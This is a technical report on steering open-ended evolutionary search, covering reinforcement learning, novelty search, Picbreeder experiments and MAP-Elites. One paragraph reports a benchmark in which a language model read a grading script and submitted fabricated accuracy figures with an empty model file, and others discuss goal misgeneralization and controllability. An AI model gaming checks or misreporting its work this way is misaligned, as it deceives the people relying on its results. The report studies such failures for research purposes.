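# Steering open-ended evolutionary search toward specified objectives

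## What open-ended search is and what directing it would mean

Open-ended search is a family of computer methods that keep producing new things, such as programs, robot designs, training tasks, mathematical constructions and AI agents. The search varies what it already has, keeps some of the results and varies those in turn, often with no fixed goal. These methods are modeled on biological evolution. *Open-endedness* (Stanley, Lehman and Soros, 2017) likens evolution to a single run of one algorithm that has produced every living thing and still hasn't finished.

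Unlike open-ended search, most machine learning starts with an objective that somebody writes down, and the run ends after an algorithm has optimized it. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, call this directed search. It is convenient because a person who wants a different result can change the objective and run the algorithm again. It is not yet settled whether a designer can similarly direct an open-ended search toward a target without stopping it from producing new things. The usual standard of comparison is the most familiar kind of directed search, in which a single agent learns from rewards.

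### One agent, one reward

In reinforcement learning (RL) an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy, written π, is its rule of behaviour: for each state, how likely it is to take each possible action. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, for which *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique* (2026) gives the standard formula:

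J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(Sₜ, Aₜ) ], with the sum running over t = 0, 1, 2, …

Here Sₜ and Aₜ are the state and action at step t, r is the reward function, and E is the average over random outcomes. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, as *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, and as γ approaches 1 all rewards count almost equally.

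In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the agent starts at the left and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and 0 for everything else. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a coin reached at step 50 adds about 6.1 to the return and one reached at step 100 adds about 3.7, so training favours the quicker route.

*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) writes the same quantity as J(π, R), with the reward as a second argument. This notation makes it easy to see that a designer can direct an RL agent by editing only the reward function R and then training. Even with the same game and learning algorithm, a different R leads to a different best policy. For example, if R gives a reward of 10 for each step the agent touches the left wall, the best policy is to stand still against that wall.

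Even a correct reward can produce agents that pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the far right end. The agents became good at the game, but when the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level. The reward was only for getting the coin, but the agents had learned to go right, which earned the same reward in every training level. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which agents trained with the coin at varying positions in the rightmost fifth of the level could then find it anywhere.

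An agent can also score well on the measure without doing what its designer meant the measure to capture. This report calls this objective hacking; in RL the usual term is reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested thirteen language models from 2024 and 2025 on multi-step computer tasks that offered shortcuts. One task was to train a model and report its accuracy figures. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking script, inferred that the script never loaded the model file, and submitted made-up figures with an empty file. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for R1-Zero, whose developer applied RL directly to a base model. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pretraining but was post-trained mainly on worked examples, had a rate of 0.6%. The two models differ in their whole post-training, so the gap can't be attributed to RL alone. Closing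 off the shortcuts cut exploit rates by 87.7% in relative terms.

So RL is a flawed standard, and matching it would be a fairly modest achievement. Still, in both cases the researchers could identify what had gone wrong by comparing behaviour with a written target, and they had something specific to change, which was the mix of levels in one case and the permissions on a folder in the other.

### The evolutionary loop

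*EvoMaestro* (Liang, He et al., 2026) describes the loop that systems such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve use to evolve programs with large language models (LLMs). The system randomly selects one or more parents from its stored programs, favoring those with higher scores. The LLM then creates a new program, either by editing one parent's code (mutation) or by combining ideas from two or more parents (crossover). An evaluator, which can be a program, a model or a person, gives the new program one or more scores. The system stores the program with its scores and repeats the loop. Many of these systems also divide the store into islands, groups of programs that evolve separately and occasionally exchange members, to preserve variety.

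Suppose someone wants a simulated two-legged robot to travel far. The population, which is the set of candidates used to produce new ones, contains three control programs. One makes the robot shuffle 3 metres, another makes it lunge and fall over at 2 metres, and the third makes it hop almost on the spot, covering half a metre. A search that selects only for distance breeds from the shuffling program, and the hopping program soon disappears from the population.

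Suppose the search also measures how much of the time both feet are off the ground. A measured feature that a search uses to decide whether two candidates differ in kind is called a behaviour descriptor. The hopper covers the least distance, but no other candidate spends any time in the air, so it gets its own niche, a region of the descriptor space in which candidates compete only with each other. The search puts the hopper in its archive, a lasting store of earlier candidates that it can select again as parents. Forty generations later, a descendant of the hopper runs 12 metres. The chain from hopper to runner is a lineage, and the hopper was a stepping stone, a candidate that scores poorly on the final goal but leads to a later success. Selecting on distance alone would have discarded the hopper. Researchers use the term deception for cases like this, where improving the score leads away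 from the goal.

Methods differ in how much weight they give to the score. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025) points to two that recur throughout this field, novelty search and MAP-Elites. Novelty search puts behavioural novelty ahead of any explicit objective, and in its pure form selects only for novelty. MAP-Elites is a quality-diversity method, meaning that it looks for the best candidate in each of many niches. A designer can also impose a minimal criterion, a pass-or-fail condition that a candidate must meet to reproduce or stay in the store, such as remaining upright for one second. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) describes an objective as pulling the search inward to a final solution, and novelty search as pushing it away from wherever it has already been.

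Running such a loop is not enough to make a search open-ended. Stanley and colleagues observe that most evolutionary algorithms converge or get stuck after perhaps a couple of days, and that even those built for divergence exhaust their search space fairly soon. Open-endedness therefore needs a further criterion to distinguish a search that will keep going from one that hasn't stopped yet.

### Novel and learnable

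*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as open-ended for a given observer exactly when the sequence of artifacts it produces is both novel to that observer and learnable. An artifact is anything the system produces, such as a program, a policy or a scientific paper. The observer sees the artifacts in order and uses a statistical model to predict later ones from earlier ones. The observer's error in predicting artifact number T after seeing the first t is written ℓ(t, T).

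Novelty: for every t and every T > t there is some T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

Learnability: for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

In the novelty condition, the observer stops learning at time t, and for every later artifact, an even less predictable one comes after it. In the learnability condition, the artifact stays the same, and a longer history always improves the observer's prediction of it. Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with a research student who reads another laboratory's papers. If the student stops reading, the new papers become more and more baffling, but if the student keeps up, each paper makes the next easier to guess.

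A noisy television shows why both novelty and learnability are needed. If the television displays only random static, an observer can learn the statistics of the static. After that, the remaining prediction error is due to chance and doesn't grow, so the static is no longer novel. If someone occasionally switches the television to an arbitrary new kind of noise, the output stays novel, but it isn't learnable because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

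Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. An aircraft design system may be open-ended for an engineering student, but it may be incomprehensible to a mouse and offer nothing new to an alien who knows all of aerodynamics. The observer's choice of error measure determines which features of an artifact count as interesting. Open-endedness also depends on how long the observer watches. AdA, an agent that learned tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants, kept showing people new abilities until novelty began to level off after about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues call such a system finitely open-ended.

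One of their examples matters a lot for steering because it shows that a fixed objective doesn't rule out open-endedness. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, improved by playing against itself, always with the objective of winning at Go. They count the series of policies it passed through as open-ended for human experts. Its moves surprised professionals, who could study them and improve, but later versions still beat those professionals. The fixed objective did limit the breadth of AlphaGo's discoveries, since the rules of the game kept them all within Go.

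Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object to this definition because an agent could keep producing novel and learnable policies forever without getting better at anything. They instead define the bit-equivalent of an expected reward as the amount of information about the environment an agent needs to earn it, and call an environment open-ended if some agent can make its average bit-equivalent grow in proportion to time. An environment that only offers a choice from a finite set of actions is never open-ended, because the information needed to identify the best action is at most the logarithm of the number of actions, and after that the agent has nothing useful left to learn.

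They construct an environment that does qualify, which amounts to an endless row of switches. Each switch has an unknown value drawn from a bell curve with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, so only about one in six is worth turning on. The agent chooses which finite set to turn on, and there is always another good switch to find. Their theory covers only bandits, the simplest RL problems, in which a choice doesn't affect the situation the agent faces next. Even so, it gives theoretical support to what AlphaGo suggests in practice, because the reward function never changes and the learning never ends.

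*TerraLingua* (2026) raises a different objection, that most definitions require researchers to choose the dimensions of analysis beforehand, while open-ended systems generate novelty along dimensions that nobody fully foresaw. Steering has the same problem, because a descriptor chosen before the run gives no information about the properties it leaves out.

### Ideal objective, explicit incentives, agent incentives

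Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman separate three levels to explain why steering an open-ended search should be harder than editing a reward. The ideal objective is what the designer wants from the search, including things too obvious to write down, such as nobody getting hurt. The explicit incentives are the selection pressure the algorithm applies. The agent incentives are whatever an agent produced by the search pursues. This third level exists only when the search produces agents that can learn, so a search for better packing algorithms involves only the first two.

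In CoinRun, the designer wants an agent that collects coins and training rewards collecting them, but the agent behaves as if its goal were to reach the right-hand wall. The mismatch is between the explicit incentives and the agent incentives. In the episode with the empty model file, the mismatch is between the ideal objective and the explicit incentives, since the task-setter wanted a trained model and the script accepted a file name.

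Ecoffet and colleagues argue that designers of a directed search almost always translate what they want straight into the explicit incentive. Someone who wants an accurate classifier, for example, rewards accuracy. The translation can be bad, as the empty file shows, but the score is at least meant to measure what the designer wants. In open-ended search the explicit incentive is often "a speculative hypothesis" about which creative forces will happen to produce what the designer wants. Someone who hopes to get intelligence by imitating evolution selects for survival and reproduction, not for intelligence itself. Evolution on Earth did produce human intelligence, but only in one branch of life, along with a vast number of other ways to survive. Humans also don't share evolution's incentive, since they have desires that once served reproduction but use birth control.

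The designer therefore controls the search only indirectly. Ecoffet and colleagues compare this to regulating an economy or allocating research funds, where a small change in the rules passes through many rounds of competition and accident before its results appear. They leave open whether outcomes can be predicted, and think there may be higher-level regularities that a designer could exploit. They also suggest an experiment to isolate the difficulty, in which a controller is given an exact statement of the ideal objective and trained to output explicit incentives that make an open-ended search achieve it. This removes the problem of writing the objective down and leaves only the question of whether any choice of incentives can achieve it.

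The contrast with RL is one of degree. The program-evolution systems that Liang and colleagues describe rank candidates by a user-supplied metric, so their explicit incentive is about as direct as an RL reward. Directing the search involves more guesswork as selection shifts from that metric to novelty, diversity or mere survival, pressures that researchers add to keep a search from stalling.

Ecoffet and colleagues think it may sometimes be desirable for the agents to outgrow their explicit incentives, as humans arguably did when they came to care about justice or art. Anyone who shares that hope has to specify which departures are welcome, and there is no obvious way to do that with a single reward function.

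### An open problem

Hughes and colleagues suggest that if open-ended systems could be made as directable as individual RL agents, existing work on objectives that keep an agent controllable might apply to them too. But nobody knows how to direct an open-ended system toward an objective while keeping it open-ended. They argue that this is harder than directing a single agent because open-ended systems often lack a well-defined objective to modify and are "increasingly unpredictable by design".

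Besides safety, they worry that in a domain as broad as all of mathematics or all proteins, an undirected search may spend its time on obscure theorems or useless molecules. They want a solution that not only follows directions but also brings unexpected and possibly important artifacts to the user's attention, including ones the user would never have asked for. People must also be able to understand what the system makes. A designer who no longer understands the artifacts can't give informed directions, and by the definition above, the system is no longer open-ended for that designer.

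Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) use the same definition in *Position* but are more pessimistic. They argue that open-ended AI gives up control in exchange for creativity. A fixed reward provides some basis for prediction, because behaviour that earns more of it becomes more likely, but open-ended systems lack that basis. Guidance that once suited the system may no longer suit it as it changes, so someone has to keep updating the guidance. They also describe a three-way conflict between speed, novelty and safety, in which improving any two must worsen the third.

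The novelty condition does imply that some future artifact will always be harder to predict than the ones before it, as the argument from unpredictability claims. But this does not by itself imply loss of control, because an artifact can be unpredictable in some respects and quite predictable in others. Professionals could not foresee AlphaGo's moves, but they could safely expect legal Go moves from a player that was getting stronger. Directing an open-ended search would similarly mean holding certain properties of its products to a target while letting the rest vary unpredictably. Experiments are needed to determine whether a given search allows this.

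Sheth and colleagues illustrate the three-way conflict but don't measure it. Their main case is OpenClaw, a popular autonomous agent that reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days of launch while its community registry grew to over 5,400 add-on skills. An audit identified 512 vulnerabilities in those skills. This is a good example of security lagging behind growth, but it doesn't compare a steered search with an unsteered one, so it can't show how much novelty is lost for a given amount of control, or whether any has to be lost.

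### Four tests of directability

To compare methods of steering, the rest of this report uses "directable" as a working term for how far a search passes the following four tests. A search can pass each test partially.

1. A designer can state the target in a form the search can act on, such as a score, a region of descriptor space or instructions to a judge. RL passes this test, with the caveat that the reward may not say what the designer meant. Pure novelty search fails it by construction, because it has no place to put a target.

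2. The products move toward the target. More of them should meet it than in the same search without steering, and the check should rely on something other than the score that did the selecting. Otherwise objective hacking would count as success. The CoinRun agents seemed to pass until someone moved the coin.

3. The designer can change direction during a run, and the products follow, without a fresh start from nothing. With an RL agent this means swapping the reward and training on. Program evolution is weak here: Liang and colleagues report that existing systems give experts little means to redirect a search, combine promising candidates or prune a lineage once a run is under way.

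4. Novelty continues. For a named observer and over a stated period, the steered search still turns out artifacts that are new and that the observer can learn from. Nobody asks this of a single RL agent, which may settle on one good policy and stay there. But an open-ended search that reaches its target and then repeats itself has become an ordinary optimizer. This is also the hardest of the four to measure. Geb, an artificial world full of evolving creatures, passed the highest bar of a well-known statistical test for open-endedness, and Stanley and colleagues still found it plain to anyone watching that neither Geb nor its rivals came anywhere near the inventiveness of nature.

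## Why scoring candidates by closeness to the goal can fail

The most obvious way to direct an evolutionary search is to score each candidate by how close it comes to the target and breed from the closest ones. This score is called fitness, and a search that selects on it is a fitness search. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley made a well-known case against fitness search. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011), they write that most ambitious objectives "do not illuminate a path to themselves".

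### The argument and its premises

The argument rests on three claims, each of which could be true without the others: the landscape is deceptive, the stepping stones don't resemble the goal, and nobody can recognize the stepping stones in advance.

Deception is easier to see on a map where each possible candidate is a point and its fitness is the height of the ground. Fitness search climbs uphill, so it can get stuck on top of a small hill, where every small change lowers the score, even if there is a mountain further away. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) compares this to a Chinese finger trap, where pulling your fingers straight apart doesn't work and you first have to push them together, which seems to trap them more tightly.

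Their working definition, which they call intuitive, is that a problem is deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm won't reach the objective in a reasonable amount of time. This is looser than the picture of a misleading score, because it counts almost any failure as deception, including cases where the score gives no information. It also makes the claim that very hard problems are deceptive nearly true by definition. That claim becomes interesting only when someone shows separately that a rising score led away from the goal.

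A score for closeness measures how much a candidate resembles the goal, but the steps that lead to a goal may not resemble it. Humans descend from flatworms, yet a flatworm doesn't look much like a human, so a breeder selecting for human likeness would have little reason to keep one. Lehman and Stanley cite John Stuart Mill, who called it a fallacy to assume that the conditions of a phenomenon must resemble the phenomenon.

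This would do little harm if the designer knew the stepping stones, because the designer could then reward them one after another, a method called incremental evolution. For example, a simulated two-legged robot falls over on every early attempt, which hides any improvement in how it swings its legs, so a trainer may begin by suspending it from a string. Lehman and Stanley accept that such training can work, but it requires detailed knowledge of the problem, which they expect designers to lack for more ambitious goals.

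Lehman and Stanley also point to biological evolution, mathematics, art and technology, none of which has a single fixed goal. These examples show that a process without an overall objective can produce remarkable things. They are weak evidence that objectives hinder progress, since we can't compare evolution on Earth with a version that had a target. Individual inventors also have many objectives, as Lehman and Stanley acknowledge.

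### Novelty search

A fairer comparison runs the same algorithm on the same problem with and without the objective. Lehman and Stanley, in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, introduced a method in 2008 that makes this possible. Novelty search keeps the ordinary evolutionary loop but replaces the fitness score with a score for being different. The designer chooses a behaviour descriptor, such as the place where a robot ends up, and the search then repeats these steps:

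1. Run a new candidate and record its behaviour, x.
2. Measure the distance from x to the behaviours of the current population and of the candidates in the archive.
3. Take the k nearest of these behaviours and average their distances from x. This average is the novelty score.
4. If the score is above a threshold, add the candidate to the archive.
5. Breed from the candidates with the highest novelty scores.

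In symbols, the novelty score is

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ), with the sum running over i = 1, …, k

where μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbour of x. Suppose k is 3. A robot that stops 2, 3 and 4 units from its three nearest neighbours scores 3. A robot that stops in an empty corner, 20, 30 and 40 units from its nearest neighbours, scores 30 and is much more likely to become a parent. Once a few dozen robots have stopped in that corner, stopping there earns very little. The archive preserves a record of past behaviours so that the search doesn't keep returning to places it has already left.

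Lehman and Stanley set k to 15 and adjusted the archive threshold during the run. If no candidate entered the archive in 2,500 evaluations, the threshold fell by 5%, and if more than four did, it rose by 20%. The program checked each candidate against the goal only to determine when to stop.

Lehman and Stanley give two reasons why novelty search doesn't have to try everything, which would take far too long. First, countless different control programs make a robot stop in the same place, so there are far fewer behaviours than programs. Second, they evolved their robots' neural networks with NEAT, an algorithm that starts with very small networks and gradually adds nodes and connections, so simple behaviours tend to come first. A walking robot can score as novel by falling over in new ways, but once it has tried them all, it has to do something else.

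### Two mazes and a walking robot

The first experiments used a simulated robot in a maze. The robot had six sensors for the distance to walls and four for the direction of the goal, which it had 400 time steps to reach. Fitness was a constant minus the straight-line distance from the robot's final position to the goal. Novelty search used that final position as its descriptor. Each method had 40 runs per maze, with up to 250,000 evaluations per run.

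Both methods solved the medium maze in every run, but novelty search took an average of 18,274 evaluations, compared with 56,334 for fitness search. As a control, Lehman and Stanley ran NEAT with parents chosen at random, and this solved the maze in 21 of 40 runs.

The hard maze has dead ends close to the goal, and the true route leads through places that score much worse. Fitness search solved it in 3 of 40 runs and random selection in 4. Novelty search solved it in 39, after an average of 35,109 evaluations. Fitness search's candidates had collected in the dead ends, which is deception in the strict sense, because following the score led the search to the wrong place.

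Straight-line distance is only one way to measure closeness to the goal. A designer with a map of the maze could instead use the distance a robot would have to travel through the corridors. A dead end next to the goal would then score badly, and the objective would stay the same. The stepping stones in this maze are easy to recognize in advance, but the experiment left that knowledge out of the fitness function. It therefore supports the claim about deception but can't test the claim that nobody knows which stepping stones lead to the goal.

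A two-legged walking robot is a better test because nobody can draw a map of the problem. In 50 runs, Lehman and Stanley rewarded either the distance a robot travelled in 15 seconds (fitness search) or the novelty of its path, sampled once a second (novelty search). Robots from novelty search travelled 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 for fitness search, and the best robots travelled 13.7 and 6.8 metres respectively. More than 40% of the fitness runs settled on gaits of fewer than four steps, while 80% of the novelty runs found a repeating stride.

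Lehman and Stanley then generated 360 random mazes whose shortest solutions ranged from 10 to 100 squares, and ran each method ten times on each maze. They report that novelty search solved significantly more of the mazes than fitness search. But every method did worse as the mazes got longer, and few mazes with a shortest path over 80 squares could be solved reliably by any of them. Ignoring the goal therefore helped mainly in mazes of moderate difficulty.

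### Picbreeder

Picbreeder, a website where visitors breed pictures, offers another kind of evidence. Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) present it in *Picbreeder* as a case study in exploring a design space collaboratively. A small network draws each picture by computing the brightness of each point from its coordinates and its distance from the centre. Visitors pick the pictures they like from a small set, and the site mutates the underlying networks to make the next set. Visitors can also publish a result for others to continue breeding. After seven years, Stanley counted almost 10,000 evolved images and more than 1,000 users in *The Picbreeder Experiment*.

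The site as a whole had no target, but its visitors found images of faces, cars, butterflies and a fairly convincing skull. The skull took 74 generations, and its ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Visitors had kept those earlier pictures because they liked them. Visitors who arrived wanting a particular kind of image often left frustrated.

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, used six images from Picbreeder as objectives. They kept Picbreeder's algorithm and image encoding, so an inability to produce the images could not explain a failure. A program, rather than a site visitor, scored each candidate by how closely its pixels, and the changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels, matched the target image. They increased the population from 15 to 150 and ran the search 20 times for each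 target, for up to 30,000 generations per run.

| Target image | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations in successful runs | Generations on Picbreeder | Average network connections in successful runs | Network connections on Picbreeder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 14 | 3,774 | 1 | 23.4 | 5 |
| Crescent | 11 | 3,500 | 12 | 26.4 | 7 |
| Eye | 1 | 4,840 | 12 | 24 | 16 |
| Warp | 0 | – | 5 | – | 12 |
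| Butterfly | 0 | – | 90 | – | 75 |
| Skull | 0 | – | 74 | – | 57 |

The skull's original lineage needed roughly 1,100 candidate pictures (74 generations of 15). Each failed attempt to recreate it went through about 4.5 million.

Even the networks that successfully recreated the Crescent had, on average, nearly four times as many connections as the original. Woolley and Stanley explain that scoring candidates by likeness to a finished picture rewards small local repairs, each of which adds structure, so the result is a patchwork. They expect patchworks to be a bad basis for further evolution, which would matter a great deal for an open-ended search, but they didn't test this by evolving the recreated images further.

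Woolley and Stanley checked whether the searches failed because the program compared images badly. When they supplied the correct network structure for the Simple image and let evolution tune only the five connection weights, 19 of 20 runs succeeded, so the measure can guide a search over a short distance. They add that a more accurate measure of likeness would make things worse, because the early ancestors of the Eye look nothing like an eye and would score even lower. This argument is convincing for measures of likeness, but it doesn't cover scores for other properties, such as left-right symmetry, which they name as the kind of early discovery that later images build on.

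The pattern of failures also fits the argument less neatly than the paper suggests. It describes the images that no run could recreate as the more complex ones. But all 20 attempts to recreate the Warp failed, even though Picbreeder users found it in five generations and its network is smaller than the Eye's. Network size and the length of the original lineage therefore can't alone explain why some images are hard to reach by selecting for likeness.

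A bigger problem for steering is that the experiment has no group that searched for the same six images without scoring likeness. Picbreeder produced the skull once, when nobody was trying to evolve it, and Woolley and Stanley say that evolving it again from scratch is virtually impossible even for a person. So the experiment compares finding any recognizable image, which Picbreeder did often, with finding a particular one, which neither people nor the program could do reliably. Woolley and Stanley argue that evolutionary algorithms should be judged by the first ability. That may be right when the purpose is discovery, but a system that may produce some other image doesn't help a designer who needs a skull.

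### Where novelty search loses its advantage

Novelty search works well when new behaviours are likely to be useful. Lehman and Stanley weakened that link by removing two of the hard maze's outer walls. The robot could then wander into empty space, where it could always find somewhere new to stop without learning anything about corridors. Novelty search solved this maze in 5 of 100 runs and fitness search in 2 of 100, so the advantage of novelty search had nearly disappeared and the remaining difference was not significant.

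A large behaviour space doesn't always cause this failure. Another test replaced the robot's final position with 200 positions sampled along its path, giving a descriptor of 400 numbers. Performance in the enclosed hard maze did not drop significantly, which the researchers attributed to NEAT trying simple networks first.

Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, offer a different explanation. In the hard maze, a robot's positions at different times are highly correlated, so the extra positions mostly repeat the same information. The correlation is lower in the medium maze, where a descriptor with eight positions did worse than the final position alone. In a third, star-shaped maze, the longer descriptor did better. Kistemaker and Whiteson suspect that the maze's many narrow corridors made the route matter as well as the endpoint, but they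 call the result puzzling.

One experiment used an artificial task with no robot. Each candidate consisted of one or more points on a grid of about 100 by 100 cells, and the goal was to move one particular point from its starting corner to the opposite corner through small mutations. When the descriptor recorded only that point's position, the search took 63,440 evaluations on average. With two irrelevant points added to the descriptor, 21 of 70 runs failed to reach the goal within 2 million evaluations, and with three added, 29 failed.

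Kistemaker and Whiteson then halved the behaviour space by treating pairs of cells as the same behaviour. In one version they paired mirror-image cells that were equally far from the goal, and the average fell to 27,427 evaluations. In the other they folded the grid along the opposite diagonal, which paired cells near the start with cells near the goal, and only 6 of 70 runs succeeded. The two spaces were the same size, but in the second, reaching the goal counted as the same behaviour as staying at the start.

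Kistemaker and Whiteson conclude that a descriptor should treat two candidates as alike when their descendants have similar prospects. They define these prospects by descendant fitness probability, the chance that a candidate will have a descendant of a given fitness after a given number of mutations. Calculating this would require knowing the fitness of every possible descendant, and a designer who knew that would already have solved the problem. They therefore warn that finding a good descriptor may be as difficult as solving the original problem.

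The maze results of Lehman and Stanley fit this account. When they divided the hard maze into a coarse grid of 16 squares and treated all positions within a square as one behaviour, novelty search slowed to 117,107 evaluations but still worked, because neighbouring positions usually have similar chances of leading to the goal. When they used the fitness score itself as the descriptor, novelty search solved the maze in only 11 of 40 runs. Under that descriptor, a robot in a dead end and a robot on the true route count as identical if they are equally far from the goal.

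Novelty search depends on knowledge about the goal, which the designer supplies through the descriptor. Kistemaker and Whiteson point out that this requires less knowledge than designing a good fitness function. The designer must know which features of behaviour affect success, but not how they affect it. For example, someone can know that a robot's position matters without knowing the way through the maze.

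### Mixing novelty with fitness

A search doesn't have to choose between the two scores. Even in 2008, Lehman and Stanley noted that novelty search has no reason to improve a solution once it has found one, and suggested handing its most promising results to a fitness search for tuning. Other researchers have combined the scores throughout the run. The simplest way is to scale both to the same range and add them up:

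score = w · novelty + (1 − w) · fitness

When fitness and novelty are weighted equally (w = 0.5), a robot with fitness 0.9 and novelty 0.1 scores 0.5. A robot further from the goal, with fitness 0.4 and novelty 0.8, scores 0.6, so it is more likely to breed. If both robots were equally novel, the one nearer the goal would score higher.

*Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms* (Gomes, Mariano and Christensen, 2015) compared six selection methods on six mazes, with 30 runs of each method on each maze. About 30% of the area was irrelevant to reaching the goal in the easiest behaviour space, and 99.5% was in an unbounded maze. One method selected on fitness alone, one on novelty alone, and two on weighted sums of both, with w at 0.5 and 0.75. The fifth, NSGA-II, treated novelty and fitness as separate objectives and favoured candidates that no other candidate beat on both, so a robot could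 survive by being close to the goal, unusual, or a good combination of the two. The sixth used a minimal criterion, which gave zero novelty to every candidate below the median fitness.

The equal-weight sum and the two-objective method solved the mazes significantly more often than each of the other four methods (p < 0.01) and did not differ significantly from each other. When the novelty weight was raised to 0.75, the sum lost most of its advantage over pure novelty search. Gomes and colleagues note that earlier work found the best weights between 0.5 and 0.8 and that the right value may depend on the task. The minimal criterion did better than pure novelty search in two of the less deceptive mazes and worse in two highly deceptive ones, where it discarded candidates that the search needed.

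These results weaken the case for "abandoning objectives" entirely. Even if a distance score does no better than chance as the only guide through a deceptive maze, it can still help when something else keeps the search from getting stuck. However, the comparison covers only mazes, all with short descriptors that suit the task.

Gomes and colleagues also measured how evenly each search explored by dividing the reachable area into 100 equal regions and comparing the spread of the robots' final positions with a perfectly even spread. The two-objective method explored only slightly less evenly than pure novelty search and produced a considerably larger share of successful robots. In these mazes, at least, the search lost little of the novelty that Sheth and colleagues claimed it must give up to gain control.

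### What this means for steering

The argument against objectives applies most strongly when a designer scores every candidate by its similarity to a finished product without knowing what the intermediate steps look like. Direct scoring can work when partial improvements lead to further progress. For example, fitness search solved the medium maze in all 40 runs, though more slowly than novelty search.

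The same problem can arise in reinforcement learning (RL). An RL agent rewarded for straight-line closeness to the goal could get stuck in the same dead end. Lehman and Stanley relate novelty search to work on RL agents rewarded for curiosity. In both fields, a designer can change the explicit incentives and keep the ideal objective.

Novelty search alone is still a poor way to specify a target, because a designer can't use it to favour one region of the search space over another. Lehman and Stanley insist that novelty is not an objective in the usual sense, since it favours no particular region and what counts as new keeps changing. The designer does have some influence through the choice of descriptor, which determines the kind of variety the search pursues, such as variety in stopping places or in ways of walking. Adding a fitness term lets the designer state a preference within that variety.

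None of these experiments changed the target during a run, so they don't show whether a mixed score could redirect a search already under way. A weighted sum also makes every candidate compete with every other, so a mediocre robot that is nearer the goal can still displace an unusual but promising one. MAP-Elites avoids this problem by comparing each candidate only with others in its niche.

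## Steering by what the archive keeps and which parents it picks

*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) presents MAP-Elites as a way to map a whole space of designs. A user names a few features, such as a robot's height and weight, and gets back the fastest robot that is tall and heavy, the fastest that is tall and light, and so on. The user can therefore ask for a particular kind of robot while still scoring every robot on speed.

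### The algorithm, line by line

The user first chooses a performance measure and the features that make up the behaviour descriptor, and divides the range of each feature into intervals. The combinations of intervals form a grid of cells, and each cell is a niche. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Start with an empty grid.
2. For the first G rounds, generate a random candidate.
3. In every later round, pick one of the filled cells, each with the same probability, and make a randomly changed copy of its occupant.
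4. Run the new candidate and measure its features, which determine its cell.
5. Measure its performance.
6. If the cell is empty or its occupant performs worse, store the new candidate there and discard the occupant. Otherwise, discard the new candidate.
7. After a set number of rounds, return the grid.

Besides the performance measure, a designer has three ways to direct this search. The descriptor (step 4) determines which candidates compete with each other. The admission rule (step 6) determines which candidates can become parents, and the parent selection rule (step 3) determines how much of the search's effort goes to each.

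Mouret and Clune used the descriptor to solve a problem from an earlier project, in which Clune and others had evolved soft robots from small cubes of muscle, soft tissue and a stiff material like bone. Evolution rarely used the bone, even though they tried many settings and environments to get more of it. They could have added a reward for bone to the score, but it is hard to know how large that reward should be, and the robots might have ended up with too much. Mouret and Clune instead made the percentage of bone one axis of the grid and body size the other, and kept distance travelled as the score. The grid filled with robots at every level of bone. Robots of the same size ranged from a fast, flexible biped resembling a rabbit to a slow robot with a heavy shell like a turtle's.

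The grid also exposed a case of objective hacking. Robots that filled about 7% of the available space were surprisingly fast, whether they were mostly muscle or mostly bone. They were upright sheets one cube thick, which benefited from a quirk of the simulator. Such a robot could have taken over the population in an ordinary search, but the grid confined it to one column, where it was easy to spot.

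### A trap with ten bits

A small artificial problem shows how much depends on the descriptor. Each candidate is a string of ten bits. The string of ten ones scores 10, and every other string scores 9 minus its number of ones. Among these others, strings with fewer ones score higher, up to 9 for ten zeros.

Steepest ascent tries all ten one-bit changes, makes the best one, and repeats this until no change improves the score. From a string with eight ones, which scores 1, it can move to nine ones (score 0) or seven ones (score 2), so it chooses seven and continues down to zero ones. It finds the best string only if it starts with nine or ten ones, which is true of 11 of the 1,024 possible strings, or about 1%.

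Now suppose a MAP-Elites archive has one niche for each possible number of ones. The search starts from one string with five ones, picks parents uniformly and flips one random bit to make each child. A child with six ones scores worse than its parent, but it enters the archive because its niche is empty. Until the search finds the best string, it can fill at most ten niches, so the string with the most ones supplies at least one parent in ten. If that string has k ones, a random flip adds another with probability (10 − k)/10. The expected number of evaluations needed to get from k ones to k + 1 is therefore at most

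10 × 10/(10 − k)

For k from 5 to 9, this gives 20, 25, 33, 50 and 100 evaluations, about 228 in total. Guessing strings at random would take 1,024 on average. In a 20-bit version that starts from ten ones, the same calculation gives at most about 1,172 evaluations, compared with about a million for random guessing.

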